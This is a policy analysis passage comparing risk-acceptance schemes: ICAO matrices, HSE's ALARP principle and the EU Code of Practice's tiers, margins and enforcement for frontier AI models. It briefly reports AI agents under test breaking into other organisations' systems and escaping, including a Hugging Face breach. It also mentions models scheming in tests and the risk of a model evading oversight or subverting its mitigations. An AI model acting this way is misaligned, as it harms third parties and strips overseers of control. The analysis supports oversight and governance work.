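Aviation has schemes for rating events that have already happened without guessing a frequency. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) explains one developed by the ARMS industry working group. The analyst asks how the event would most credibly have ended if it had become an accident, and how well the remaining barriers would have prevented that accident. The answers lead to one of 13 cells, with scores that rise exponentially from 1 to 2,500.

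The 85 closest encounters between airplanes and helicopters near Reagan airport could credibly have ended in a collision, and close to the runway little was left to prevent one except the controller and the pilots' eyesight. The FAA reviewers mainly asked whether anyone had broken a rule, but an ARMS analyst would probably have given these events high scores either way.

Analysts can also add up the scores to follow the trend in an operation, which they can't do with colours. The total can be misleading, because 2,500 harmless reports add up to the same score as one event in the worst category. Encouraging staff to report more would also raise the total without any increase in danger.

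ARMS works only after an event, so it can't assess a new helicopter route before it opens. An organisation must first work out which barriers protect its operations, and the method assumes that accidents develop along a chain that a barrier can break. The working group no longer meets, and nobody has reviewed the method since 2010. The EU has since made a similar approach official in the European Risk Classification Scheme, which has applied since 2023. National authorities use it to score reported events by the likely accident and by the barriers that stopped it, failed or remained.

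### An AI misuse scenario on the grid

Suppose a developer must assess the risk that someone uses its model to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. On ICAO's grid, the severity is Catastrophic. It would still be Catastrophic if safeguards cut the death toll by 99%, so in practice the decision depends only on the likelihood rating.

| Assessor's reasoning | ICAO class | Index | Result |
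|---|---|---|---|
| "It is unlikely, but it could happen" | Remote | 3A | Intolerable |
| "Nothing like it has ever happened" | Improbable | 2A | Tolerable |
| "It is almost inconceivable" | Extremely improbable | 1A | Tolerable |

The first two statements could come from the same person about the same model. ICAO's definition of Improbable includes "not known to have occurred", which suits a mature industry with a long record but would make almost every unprecedented disaster tolerable for a technology that is a few years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates are 0.3% a year and 1.5% with highly capable AI, or one such epidemic in about 330 years and one in about 67. ICAO's wording doesn't determine which row either estimate belongs in.

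A numerical scale would remove the ambiguity but not the uncertainty. Suppose a developer sets a limit of one such event in 10,000 years, and credible estimates for its model range from one in 100 years to one in a million. That range covers four tenfold bands. An assessor who picks one in 50,000 would pass the model, and a colleague who picks one in 5,000 would fail it. Safeguards that stop nine attacks in ten would lower every estimate by one band, but the limit would still fall within the range.

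The developer could plot the whole range as a vertical bar and judge the risk by its upper end. Safeguards would then have to stop 99 attacks in 100, and the assessor could no longer pass the model by choosing a convenient point within the range. But this rule may block models whose real risk is low, and it gives developers a reason to argue for narrower ranges than the evidence supports.

*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* raises similar doubts about other deliberate threats. It advises against ranking them qualitatively, partly because such rankings hide differences when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Any AI matrix with an open-ended top class would have the same problem.

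Scoring barriers may suit AI incidents better. After the Hugging Face breach, for instance, investigators could have asked what the worst credible outcome was and which remaining controls could have stopped the agents from causing it. Developers would first need to agree on a list of barriers. Even then, a score for one breach would not show how likely the next one is.

Measure 3.4 of the EU Code allows a developer to present its risk estimates as a matrix but does not require it. Among the frameworks described so far, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to a matrix, but its tiers grade what a model can do. A developer that used a matrix under the Code could define the classes and draw the coloured regions itself. Unless it fixed both before testing the model, it could adjust them until a risk turned green, as the airline staff do with their definitions.

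## Tolerable risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

A risk matrix sorts risks into regions, but a manager can't tell from it how much to reduce a risk in the middle, or tolerable, region. British regulators decide this using the principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever creates a tolerable risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains how it applies the principle in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

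### Three regions and their duties

HSE gives rough boundaries for the yearly chance that a person exposed to a hazard will die from it.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop the activity |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Assess the risk on the best evidence, reduce it until it is ALARP, and review it periodically |
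| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the controls working, and take any further step that is reasonably practicable |

HSE calls a risk tolerable if society is willing to live with it for a benefit, such as jobs or electricity, and is confident that somebody is controlling it properly. Some individuals may still object. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because others impose the risk on the public.

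An operator can't use ALARP to justify a risk in the unacceptable region. If miners face a 1 in 500 chance of dying each year, the company can't keep the mine open by showing that better roof supports would cost too much. HSE does allow an activity to continue for "exceptional reasons", and it accepts that emergency crews may briefly take an intolerable risk to save lives. These exceptions depend on the purpose of the activity, not on the cost of a missing safeguard. HSE also believes that society rejects some hazards, however unlikely, because the consequences are too extreme.

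The bottom region is stricter than ICAO's acceptable one because British law still requires any reasonably practicable risk reduction there, although HSE wouldn't usually press for one.

### From a coal mine to nuclear power

The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An employer could escape liability only by proving that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a sacrifice slightly greater than the risk wasn't enough. Parliament wrote "so far as is reasonably practicable" into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and HSE applies the *Edwards* test to both that phrase and ALARP.

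The upper limit came later, from nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in 1988 and described this use of "tolerable" as new. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which dealt with sites where major chemical accidents could happen, the 1992 edition defined three regions. The 2001 document extended the scheme to every hazard that HSE regulates.

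HSE calls its numbers guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, workers in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) had a 1 in 12,984 chance of being killed at work, about one-thirteenth of the limit. So in most workplaces, the duty to reduce the risk matters more than the limit.

HSE proposes that the chance of an accident at a single industrial site killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 per year. It based this limit on the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament had discussed and ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns against applying the limit to very different risks, such as burst dams or crowd crushes, so a developer couldn't apply it directly to an AI model.

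Public concern can also justify action when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s the average yearly risk of dying in a gas accident was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is broadly acceptable by HSE's figures. HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because they were exposing tenants to more danger than the national average showed.

### Gross disproportion in numbers

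HSE's test compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefit in money. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft by British pipeline operators that summarises HSE's view, gives it as a formula. A firm may decline a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

The **disproportion factor** is the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. It is always above 1, and under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* it increases with the risk.

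HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, at 2001 prices. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that a particular person's life has that price. The figure is now old, and the pipeline operators changed theirs when they revised *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026).

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all ten workers. An extra shut-off valve would cut the annual chance to 1 in 10,000 for the plant's remaining 25 years. The calculation below leaves out injuries and does not discount future sums.

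- **Lives:** the yearly chance falls by 0.0004, so the valve prevents 0.0004 × 10 × 25 = 0.1 deaths on average. At £1 million each, that is worth £100,000.
- **Cost:** the valve costs £600,000 to install and maintain. An explosion would also destroy £10 million of equipment, so the valve saves the firm 0.0004 × 25 × £10 million = £100,000. HSE deducts such savings, which leaves a net cost of £500,000.

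The cost is five times the benefit, and the decision depends on the factor.

| Disproportion factor | Most the firm must spend | Must it fit the valve? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost–benefit test) | £100,000 | No |
| 3 | £300,000 | No |
| 10 | £1 million | Yes |

Each worker's risk of 1 in 2,000 is close to the limit of 1 in 1,000, so an inspector would have good reason to insist on a high factor. But the formula doesn't determine whether the factor should be 3 or 10, and a firm that chose its own factor could often choose the outcome too.

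HSE also excludes a firm's ability to pay from the calculation, and the firm can't inflate the cost by pricing a more expensive safeguard than it needs. The firm can't use cost–benefit analysis to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

An economist might object that spending £500,000 to prevent a tenth of a death is wasteful when the same money could prevent more deaths elsewhere. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to reconcile the principle with ordinary cost–benefit analysis, which rejects any measure that costs more than it is worth. HSE defends the bias as erring on the side of safety. The bias also makes practical sense, since a chemical company that saves £500,000 on a valve is unlikely to spend it on preventing deaths elsewhere.

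### ICAO and the FAA

ICAO's three risk regions resemble HSE's, but the list of abbreviations in ICAO's 2018 manual doesn't include ALARP. The list does include ALoSP, the "acceptable level of safety performance", which a state's authorities agree for their whole aviation system and express through indicators and targets. ALoSP can show whether a country's aviation is safe enough overall, but not whether a particular airline should buy another safeguard.

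The FAA words the idea more weakly than HSE. It already calls a medium risk acceptable, and describes reducing it to the "lowest practicable" level as "desirable", taking account of sensible use of resources. An FAA manager may therefore leave a medium risk unreduced without proving anything about cost. A British employer whose risk falls in the middle region must reduce it or prove that doing so would be grossly disproportionate.

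The FAA's rules for airlines must also meet cost–benefit requirements. A safeguard like the valve, whose net cost is five times its benefit, would fail an ordinary cost–benefit test, although HSE might require it.

### The argument for ALARP in frontier AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend ALARP for frontier AI. They are researchers at the University of York, and their main subject is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term without the habit of managing risk from the start of design. ALARP takes up a short passage, but their reasoning has four premises:

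1. Frontier models are safety-critical in some uses, because a failure could kill people or do great damage. Methods from other safety-critical industries are therefore worth trying.
2. Developers can't eliminate every hazard. Training data is too vast for them to remove everything relevant to weapons, for example, and training a model to refuse requests is imperfect. Somebody must decide how much residual risk to tolerate.
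3. Multiplying probability by severity breaks down for an existential catastrophe. Even a negligible chance of it would seem to make the risk infinite.
4. ALARP eases this difficulty, because the person who owns the risk may deploy the system once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

The first premise is too weak to show that ALARP in particular will transfer. British nuclear operators apply ALARP under a licence, and inspectors can challenge their figures. The second premise is sound for a model that already exists, but a company deciding whether to train one can still eliminate the hazard by not building it. HSE also allows for this. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because nobody could rely on any method of controlling workers' exposure.

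The other two premises run into more serious trouble.

### If the severity has no limit

If human extinction were infinitely bad, ALARP would make matters worse. Any safeguard that lowered the probability of extinction would have infinite benefit, so no cost could be grossly disproportionate, and the developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever.

One reply is to put a large but finite value on the loss. Valuing eight billion lives at HSE's £1 million each gives £8 quadrillion. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth £8 billion, and with a disproportion factor of 10 a developer would have to spend up to £80 billion on it. For a cut of one in a billion, the limit would be £80 million. These sums are at least usable, but the £1 million figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and it leaves out future generations.

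The finite value doesn't remove the other difficulty, which is HSE's view that some consequences are too extreme to risk at any likelihood. Extinction is an obvious candidate, and if it belongs in the unacceptable region, ALARP doesn't apply to it. Feakins and colleagues cite HSE's document but don't mention an upper limit in their passage on ALARP. A defender could answer that HSE built its scheme for nuclear power, and Britain still licenses reactors even though the worst accidents are terrible. That is a fair point about disasters from which a country can recover. For anything worse, somebody would first have to decide whether any probability is low enough, and ALARP provides no way to decide that.

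### Who pays and who gets hurt

A developer has a motive to judge the next safeguard too expensive, because it pays for the safeguards itself. Most of the people an engineered epidemic would kill have never dealt with the company.

This is true of most employers, which is partly why the test is weighted towards safety. HSE counts a death at its full value to society, whatever the firm would lose, and courts can overrule the firm's judgement. The conflict of interest is therefore more an argument for outside scrutiny than against ALARP. The York researchers say regulators, users and developers should all help decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but the "risk owner" then decides whether to accept it or spend more. If the developer is the risk owner and nobody checks its calculations, the most important safeguard in the British system is missing.

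HSE is more tolerant of some risks on the assumption that the people exposed to them also benefit, for example through jobs at a nearby chemical plant. But someone in a country where the model isn't on sale could die in the epidemic without having gained anything from the model.

### Is losing the race a cost?

A company that spends an extra month on safeguards may lose customers to a rival. If it could count those losses as a cost of the safeguards, almost any delay would look grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

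HSE counts the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and any productivity lost as a direct result, so the cost of engineers and computers idle during the delay would count. Whether lost market share counts is less clear. HSE won't let a firm offset the cost of a safeguard with extra profits that depend on the state of the market. It would be consistent to leave out market-dependent losses too, though HSE doesn't discuss that case.

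Developers can also argue that delay is dangerous because it lets a less careful company take the lead. Under Anthropic's policy, for instance, competitors are a factor in deciding whether to pause. HSE considers a similar argument about railways, that higher fares might push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. It says a railway operator needn't consider this, because the operator can't control or reliably predict what those passengers will do, and it leaves the question to the government. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't treat its own obligations as smaller because a rival might be careless.

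The argument might still be factually correct. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already available, attackers can use that one, and delaying a second model prevents little harm. Under ALARP, this would reduce the estimated benefit of the delay, and the developer would need evidence for the argument.

### No settled good practice

British firms rarely do the full calculation. They follow good practice, which HSE takes from codes, standards and industry guidance, on the assumption that whoever adopted the practice had already struck the right balance. Feakins and colleagues concede that frontier AI lacks the standards that other industries use to set their safety requirements, and call this lack one of the most significant challenges.

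ALARP can still apply where good practice is lacking. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says its ALARP guidance is for unusual work where good practice is not yet established, or where there is a risk of disaster. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. Firms in that position have to compare the options themselves, starting from one they already know to be practicable. If one developer already screens requests for help with pathogens, another would struggle to argue that screening is impracticable.

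Following industry practice is dangerous when the whole industry is doing too little. HSE reserves the right to find existing practice inadequate, but this requires a regulator that understands the technology. HSE also distinguishes hazards with no agreed controls from hazards with no controls that anyone could trust to work. It treats the second kind as unacceptable and would consider a ban. By that standard, if no known method could reliably keep a future model under human control, its developer couldn't justify the risk by showing that it had tried everything practicable.

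### What does one more safeguard buy?

The calculation requires an estimate of how much harm a safeguard prevents, and developers seldom have one. Feakins and colleagues mention training by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research that cut a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) in tests from over 10% to under 1%. To convert that reduction into deaths prevented, developers would need to know how likely scheming is to lead to a disaster, and nobody does.

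ALARP can work despite some of this ignorance. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE accepts likelihoods expressed in words such as "negligible" and often relies on common-sense comparisons of cost and risk. A developer can also work backwards and calculate how small a safeguard's benefit would have to be for its cost to be grossly disproportionate.

Suppose a safeguard against biological misuse costs £50 million a year and the disproportion factor is 10. If preventing a death is valued at £1 million, and injuries and economic damage are ignored, the safeguard is worth having if it prevents an average of five deaths a year (5 × £1 million × 10 = £50 million). For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that means lowering the yearly probability by 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. If highly capable AI raised that probability from 0.3% to 1.5%, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's median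 estimates, the safeguard would need to remove only about 1/240 of the increase.

The forecast covers AI in general, so one company's share would be smaller, and a safeguard does little if attackers can switch to another model. The forecasters could also be wrong by a large factor. Even so, to reject the safeguard, a developer would have to argue that it removed less than half a percent of the added risk. Under *Edwards*, the developer has to prove this, and not knowing the benefit is no defence. HSE is stricter still when likelihood is very uncertain. It assumes the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences.

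### The nearest wording in EU law

The EU has no ALARP test for AI. Signatories of the Code promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and "appropriate" mitigations. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

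Neither definition mentions cost, so the Code seems to give developers less room than ALARP to call a safeguard too expensive. HSE treats state-of-the-art rules as a separate kind of criterion and criticises them for ignoring how costs compare with benefits. If applied everywhere, for example, they would require furniture factories to be as clean as pharmaceutical plants. That objection is weaker for a handful of wealthy companies with potentially catastrophic products. But under the Code, developers aim to reduce risk to a level they find acceptable by their own criteria, which are mostly tiers of model capability. Under ALARP, the duty to reduce risk continues after the risk has fallen below the upper limit, and even after it has become broadly acceptable.

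Article 9 of the AI Act is closer to the British approach. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be "judged to be acceptable". As under HSE's scheme, providers have to both reduce risk and meet a limit, but the Act gives no number for the limit.

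On its own, "technically feasible" is a stricter standard than "reasonably practicable", because a very expensive safeguard may still be feasible. But the legislators also limited Article 9 to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and a provider could argue that this allows it to consider cost. A company that built a frontier model into hiring software would have to meet Article 9 for that software. The developer of the underlying model would instead follow the Code's wording when deciding whether the model gives too much help to someone making a pathogen.

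## How the EU Code decides that a systemic risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4 of the EU Code, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. It sets out the criteria in its framework, applies them with a safety margin, and changes its plans if a risk does not meet them. It must then explain its conclusion to the AI Office in a Model Report for each model it places on the EU market.

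Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the developer must decide whether the risk of cyber offence is acceptable. The figures in this example are invented.

### Defining the tiers

The main criterion is a set of systemic risk tiers, each corresponding to a level of risk. Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also use how the model tends to behave, estimates of risk or other metrics. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

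That last condition requires a developer to plan for a more capable model before it has one. The framework must also include a forecast of when the developer will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on estimates made jointly with other developers.

The developer in the example defines three tiers for cyber offence and lists the safeguards for each.

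| Tier | What the model can do without human help | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve beginners' hacking exercises | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | Break into a simulated small company in at least 10% of attempts | Also filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts |
| 3 | Break into a simulated, well-defended power company in at least 10% of attempts | Also access for vetted users only, and stronger protection against theft of the model |

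A model can reach Tier 3 and still be acceptable if the Tier 3 safeguards are in place, so a tier is not a limit in the way that a red cell in a risk matrix is. The developer has to explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method ensures that the risk really is acceptable.

That justification is the hardest part to write, because a 10% success rate in a simulation isn't the probability of a blackout in a real city. To connect the two, the developer would need a risk model like the ones Murray and colleagues built for ransomware. The developer must take into account its own estimate of probability and severity when it judges acceptability, but it doesn't have to build that estimate into the tiers.

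Developers may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks that every signatory must consider. Manipulation is one of those four, so developers must define measurable tiers for it even though researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers manipulation but sets no levels for it, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.

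### The safety margin

The developer must apply its criteria with a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- **The sources of risk** may change. For example, a model's abilities may improve after the assessment.
- **The assessment** may be wrong, because testers failed to draw out everything the model can do or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- **The mitigations** may fail if somebody, or the model itself, gets round them, switches them off or subverts them.

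In the example, the model breaks into the simulated power company in 2 of 50 attempts, or 4%, which is below the Tier 3 threshold of 10%. But the developer's earlier models improved by half in the months after release, as users connected them to better tools. Outside testers have also tended to get twice the success rate its own staff got. Allowing for both gives 4% × 1.5 × 2 = 12%, so the developer treats the model as Tier 3.

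Fifty attempts are also too few to rule out a true rate of 10% when two of them succeed, even without the two allowances. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%.

Uncertainty about mitigations also affects the judgement. Suppose the developer's filter stops 95% of harmful requests in its own tests, but attackers found ways round earlier filters within weeks. If the developer therefore assumes the filter will stop only 80%, its estimate of the share that gets through quadruples from 5% to 20%.

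The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code doesn't specify its size. Another developer with the same test results might judge that outside testers do only 20% better than its own staff. Its adjusted rate would be 4% × 1.5 × 1.2 = 7.2%, and the same model would stay in Tier 2 and go on general sale. Both developers' margins would cover the required uncertainties.

### When a risk fails

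Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as release. A developer may proceed with any of them only if it has found the risks acceptable, and it must also act if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable. Before proceeding, it must do three things:

1. Keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.
2. Add safety or security mitigations.
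3. Identify and analyse the risks again, and make a new decision on whether they are acceptable.

The example model fails the assessment for general release because the developer's framework allows only vetted users at Tier 3. The developer therefore limits access to 200 security firms and infrastructure operators, improves its protection against theft and repeats the assessment. The model's abilities haven't changed, but an amateur criminal can no longer sign up for it. The main remaining dangers are a stolen customer account and theft of the model itself. If the developer finds that its safeguards control these well enough, it can accept the risk and release the model to the vetted users. But since the model now counts as top-tier, the developer also needs to define a fourth tier.

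Anthropic similarly restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) treats this as the kind of mitigation that EU guidance suggests, and the Code lists access for vetted users among its examples.

The developer in the example wrote its Tier 3 safeguards before it saw the test results. According to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, this order keeps companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited because a developer can update its framework. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. If it updates the framework, it must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business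 days of confirming it, with a log of what changed and why. A developer that disliked the 12% result could raise the Tier 3 threshold to 15% if it was willing to defend the change.

Under Measure 4.2, a developer can make a risk count as acceptable by changing the standard. The FAA's order looks less strict because it lets the most senior managers accept a high risk, but those managers are departing from a standard that somebody else set, and the departure is recorded.

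### The written justification

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also describe how the developer decided to proceed and whether outsiders, such as independent evaluators, influenced that decision. Finally, it must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

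Those conditions make it possible to check the judgement later. In the example, the developer might list an attack through a stolen customer account, signs that somebody has copied the model, or a test score close to the new fourth tier. A condition such as "a material change in risk" would be much less useful, because the developer could argue indefinitely about whether one had happened.

The developer must update the report when a listed condition occurs. Near misses, new tools and discoveries that undermine the original tests are also grounds for an update. If the developer plans a change to the model that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it generally has to send the AI Office an updated report every six months.

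The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve it before release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, provided that the developer promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Aviation regulators certify an airliner's design before it carries passengers, whereas the AI Office may first read the case for releasing a model on the day the public starts using it.

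### The shortcut for similar models

A developer can do less work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as safe. The developer applies the test in Appendix 2 of the Code separately to each systemic risk.

The older model, called the safe reference model, must either have gone on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full process, with its report in the AI Office's hands. The developer must know enough about how it works, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if three things are true:

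- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from negligible error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

If a model passes for a given risk, the developer needn't give independent evaluators free access after release to study that risk. If it passes for every risk, the six-monthly updates aren't required either.

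Suppose the developer builds a smaller, cheaper version of its cyber model and wants to sell it to everyone. The smaller model scores lower on every benchmark, but it still fails the test. The first model was acceptable only because the developer limited access to vetted users, and a public release would let amateur criminals use the new one. The developer would have to keep the same restrictions, or compare the new model with an older one that it already sold to the public.

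Aviation regulators similarly require new airliners to be at least as safe as earlier ones, but they start from a measured accident rate. A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even though nobody applied Commitment 4 to it, so the comparison may rest on little more than the absence of known problems. Small increases might also build up. If a company released five models in a row, each using its predecessor as the reference and scoring 2% higher, the last would score about 8% higher than the first. Appendix 2 doesn't expressly rule this out, though each reference must itself have completed the full process.

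### Can a rival's model lower the bar?

Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let the company relax its limits if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little risk if criminals can already use another.

The AI Office and the signatories discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026 at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where they work out how to apply the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office stressed that developers should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The trade magazine article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that the AI Office published its report of the meeting on 3 August and attached strict requirements for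 evidence and procedure, but had not yet settled how to judge whether a rival's model is less safe.

This guidance is directly relevant to Commitment 4, and it is more permissive than the wording of Measure 4.2, which has no exception for competition. One way to reconcile them is to treat a rival's model as evidence of how much harm a release would add, while still requiring the developer to show that the resulting risk is acceptable. But the developer couldn't use a rival's closed model as a safe reference under Appendix 2, because it wouldn't know enough about that model.

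### The limits nobody has set

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to find both each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable, but the Code doesn't prescribe a way to combine the separate risks. Suppose the developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of severe harm from each of the four risks that all signatories must consider. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year is about 4 in 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on a maximum for the whole model, which the Code doesn't set either.

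Tiers are even harder to combine than probabilities, because Tier 3 for cyber offence can't be added to Tier 1 for biological weapons. Engineers who certify airliners avoid this problem by starting from a limit for all catastrophic system failures together and dividing it among about 100 possible failures. A developer could do the same, but would first have to choose a limit for its total risk.

Risks can also make each other worse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were both a cyber problem and a control problem. A model with moderate scores for both hacking and evading oversight may be more dangerous than either tier alone would indicate. A developer that checked each tier separately would miss this.

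### Reasons for flexibility, and objections

In the chapter's recitals, the AI Office calls finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "an evolving challenge" and says the drafters wanted to encourage developers to improve on current methods. They wanted companies that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently to get credit for it, and they wanted scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk. A fixed margin or test score set in July 2025 would probably have been out of date within months.

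Siméon Campos, who founded the non-profit SaferAI, offers another defence in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*. Standards can prescribe steps, or set a goal and check whether companies reach it. The Code puts a general duty to keep risk at acceptable levels above its detailed measures, which exist to serve that duty. Campos argues that this makes the rules harder to game, because a company can't comply by satisfying a measure on paper while defeating its purpose.

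That is a good argument against box-ticking. For example, a developer that ran all the required tests on a deliberately weakened model would breach the general duty. The argument works less well for the acceptance decision, because each company defines "acceptable" risk for itself, so a company with lax tiers can fully meet its own goal.

In July 2025 CSET described a similar problem in the companies' existing practice. It wrote that developers had almost never defined thresholds for acceptable risk and that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. It considered the Code much more rigorous but criticized the chapter for its lack of transparency. Developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may never see the reasoning.

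The flexible approach therefore relies on a regulator that can tell a good justification from a bad one. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter saw this and recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff and that the Commission review the Code regularly, for instance every two years. Officials can compare several companies' confidential reports, which the public can't do, so a tier that one company sets too high may be obvious to them.

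### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding information, obtaining access to models and recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company with inadequate safeguards can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as reported in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

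The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August, while Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, gives 24 August. In one set, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself.

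On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained the request to journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission did not have complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

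This is a serious problem for Commitment 4. A near miss is supposed to make a developer reconsider its justification, but a developer can't respond to a near miss it hasn't noticed.

The Act may not apply to models that are still being tested. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If the official is right, signatories have promised more than the Act requires, because Measure 4.2 also covers development.

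Virkkunen has suggested a simpler rule than the Code's, that a company which calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Commitment 4 allows this if the company's safeguards bring the risk down to a level it has justified as acceptable. A formal case might show which view the Commission will enforce. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which cites unnamed sources, the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, and might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The questions that have become public are about testing, monitoring and incidents, not how the companies chose their tiers or set their margins.

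## How AI developers' own frameworks decide

The Code lets each company define acceptable risk, so the definition has to come from the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. Twelve developers had published one by the end of 2025, as they had promised at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all decide by some mixture of three rules:

- A **capability rule** ties a level of ability to a set of safeguards, which the developer must have in place once a model reaches that level.
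- An **overall judgement** asks whether the remaining risk is low enough, in words such as "moderate" or "sufficiently minimized".
- A **comparison** asks how much the model adds to what people can already do with other tools, including rivals' models.

### The rules in five frameworks

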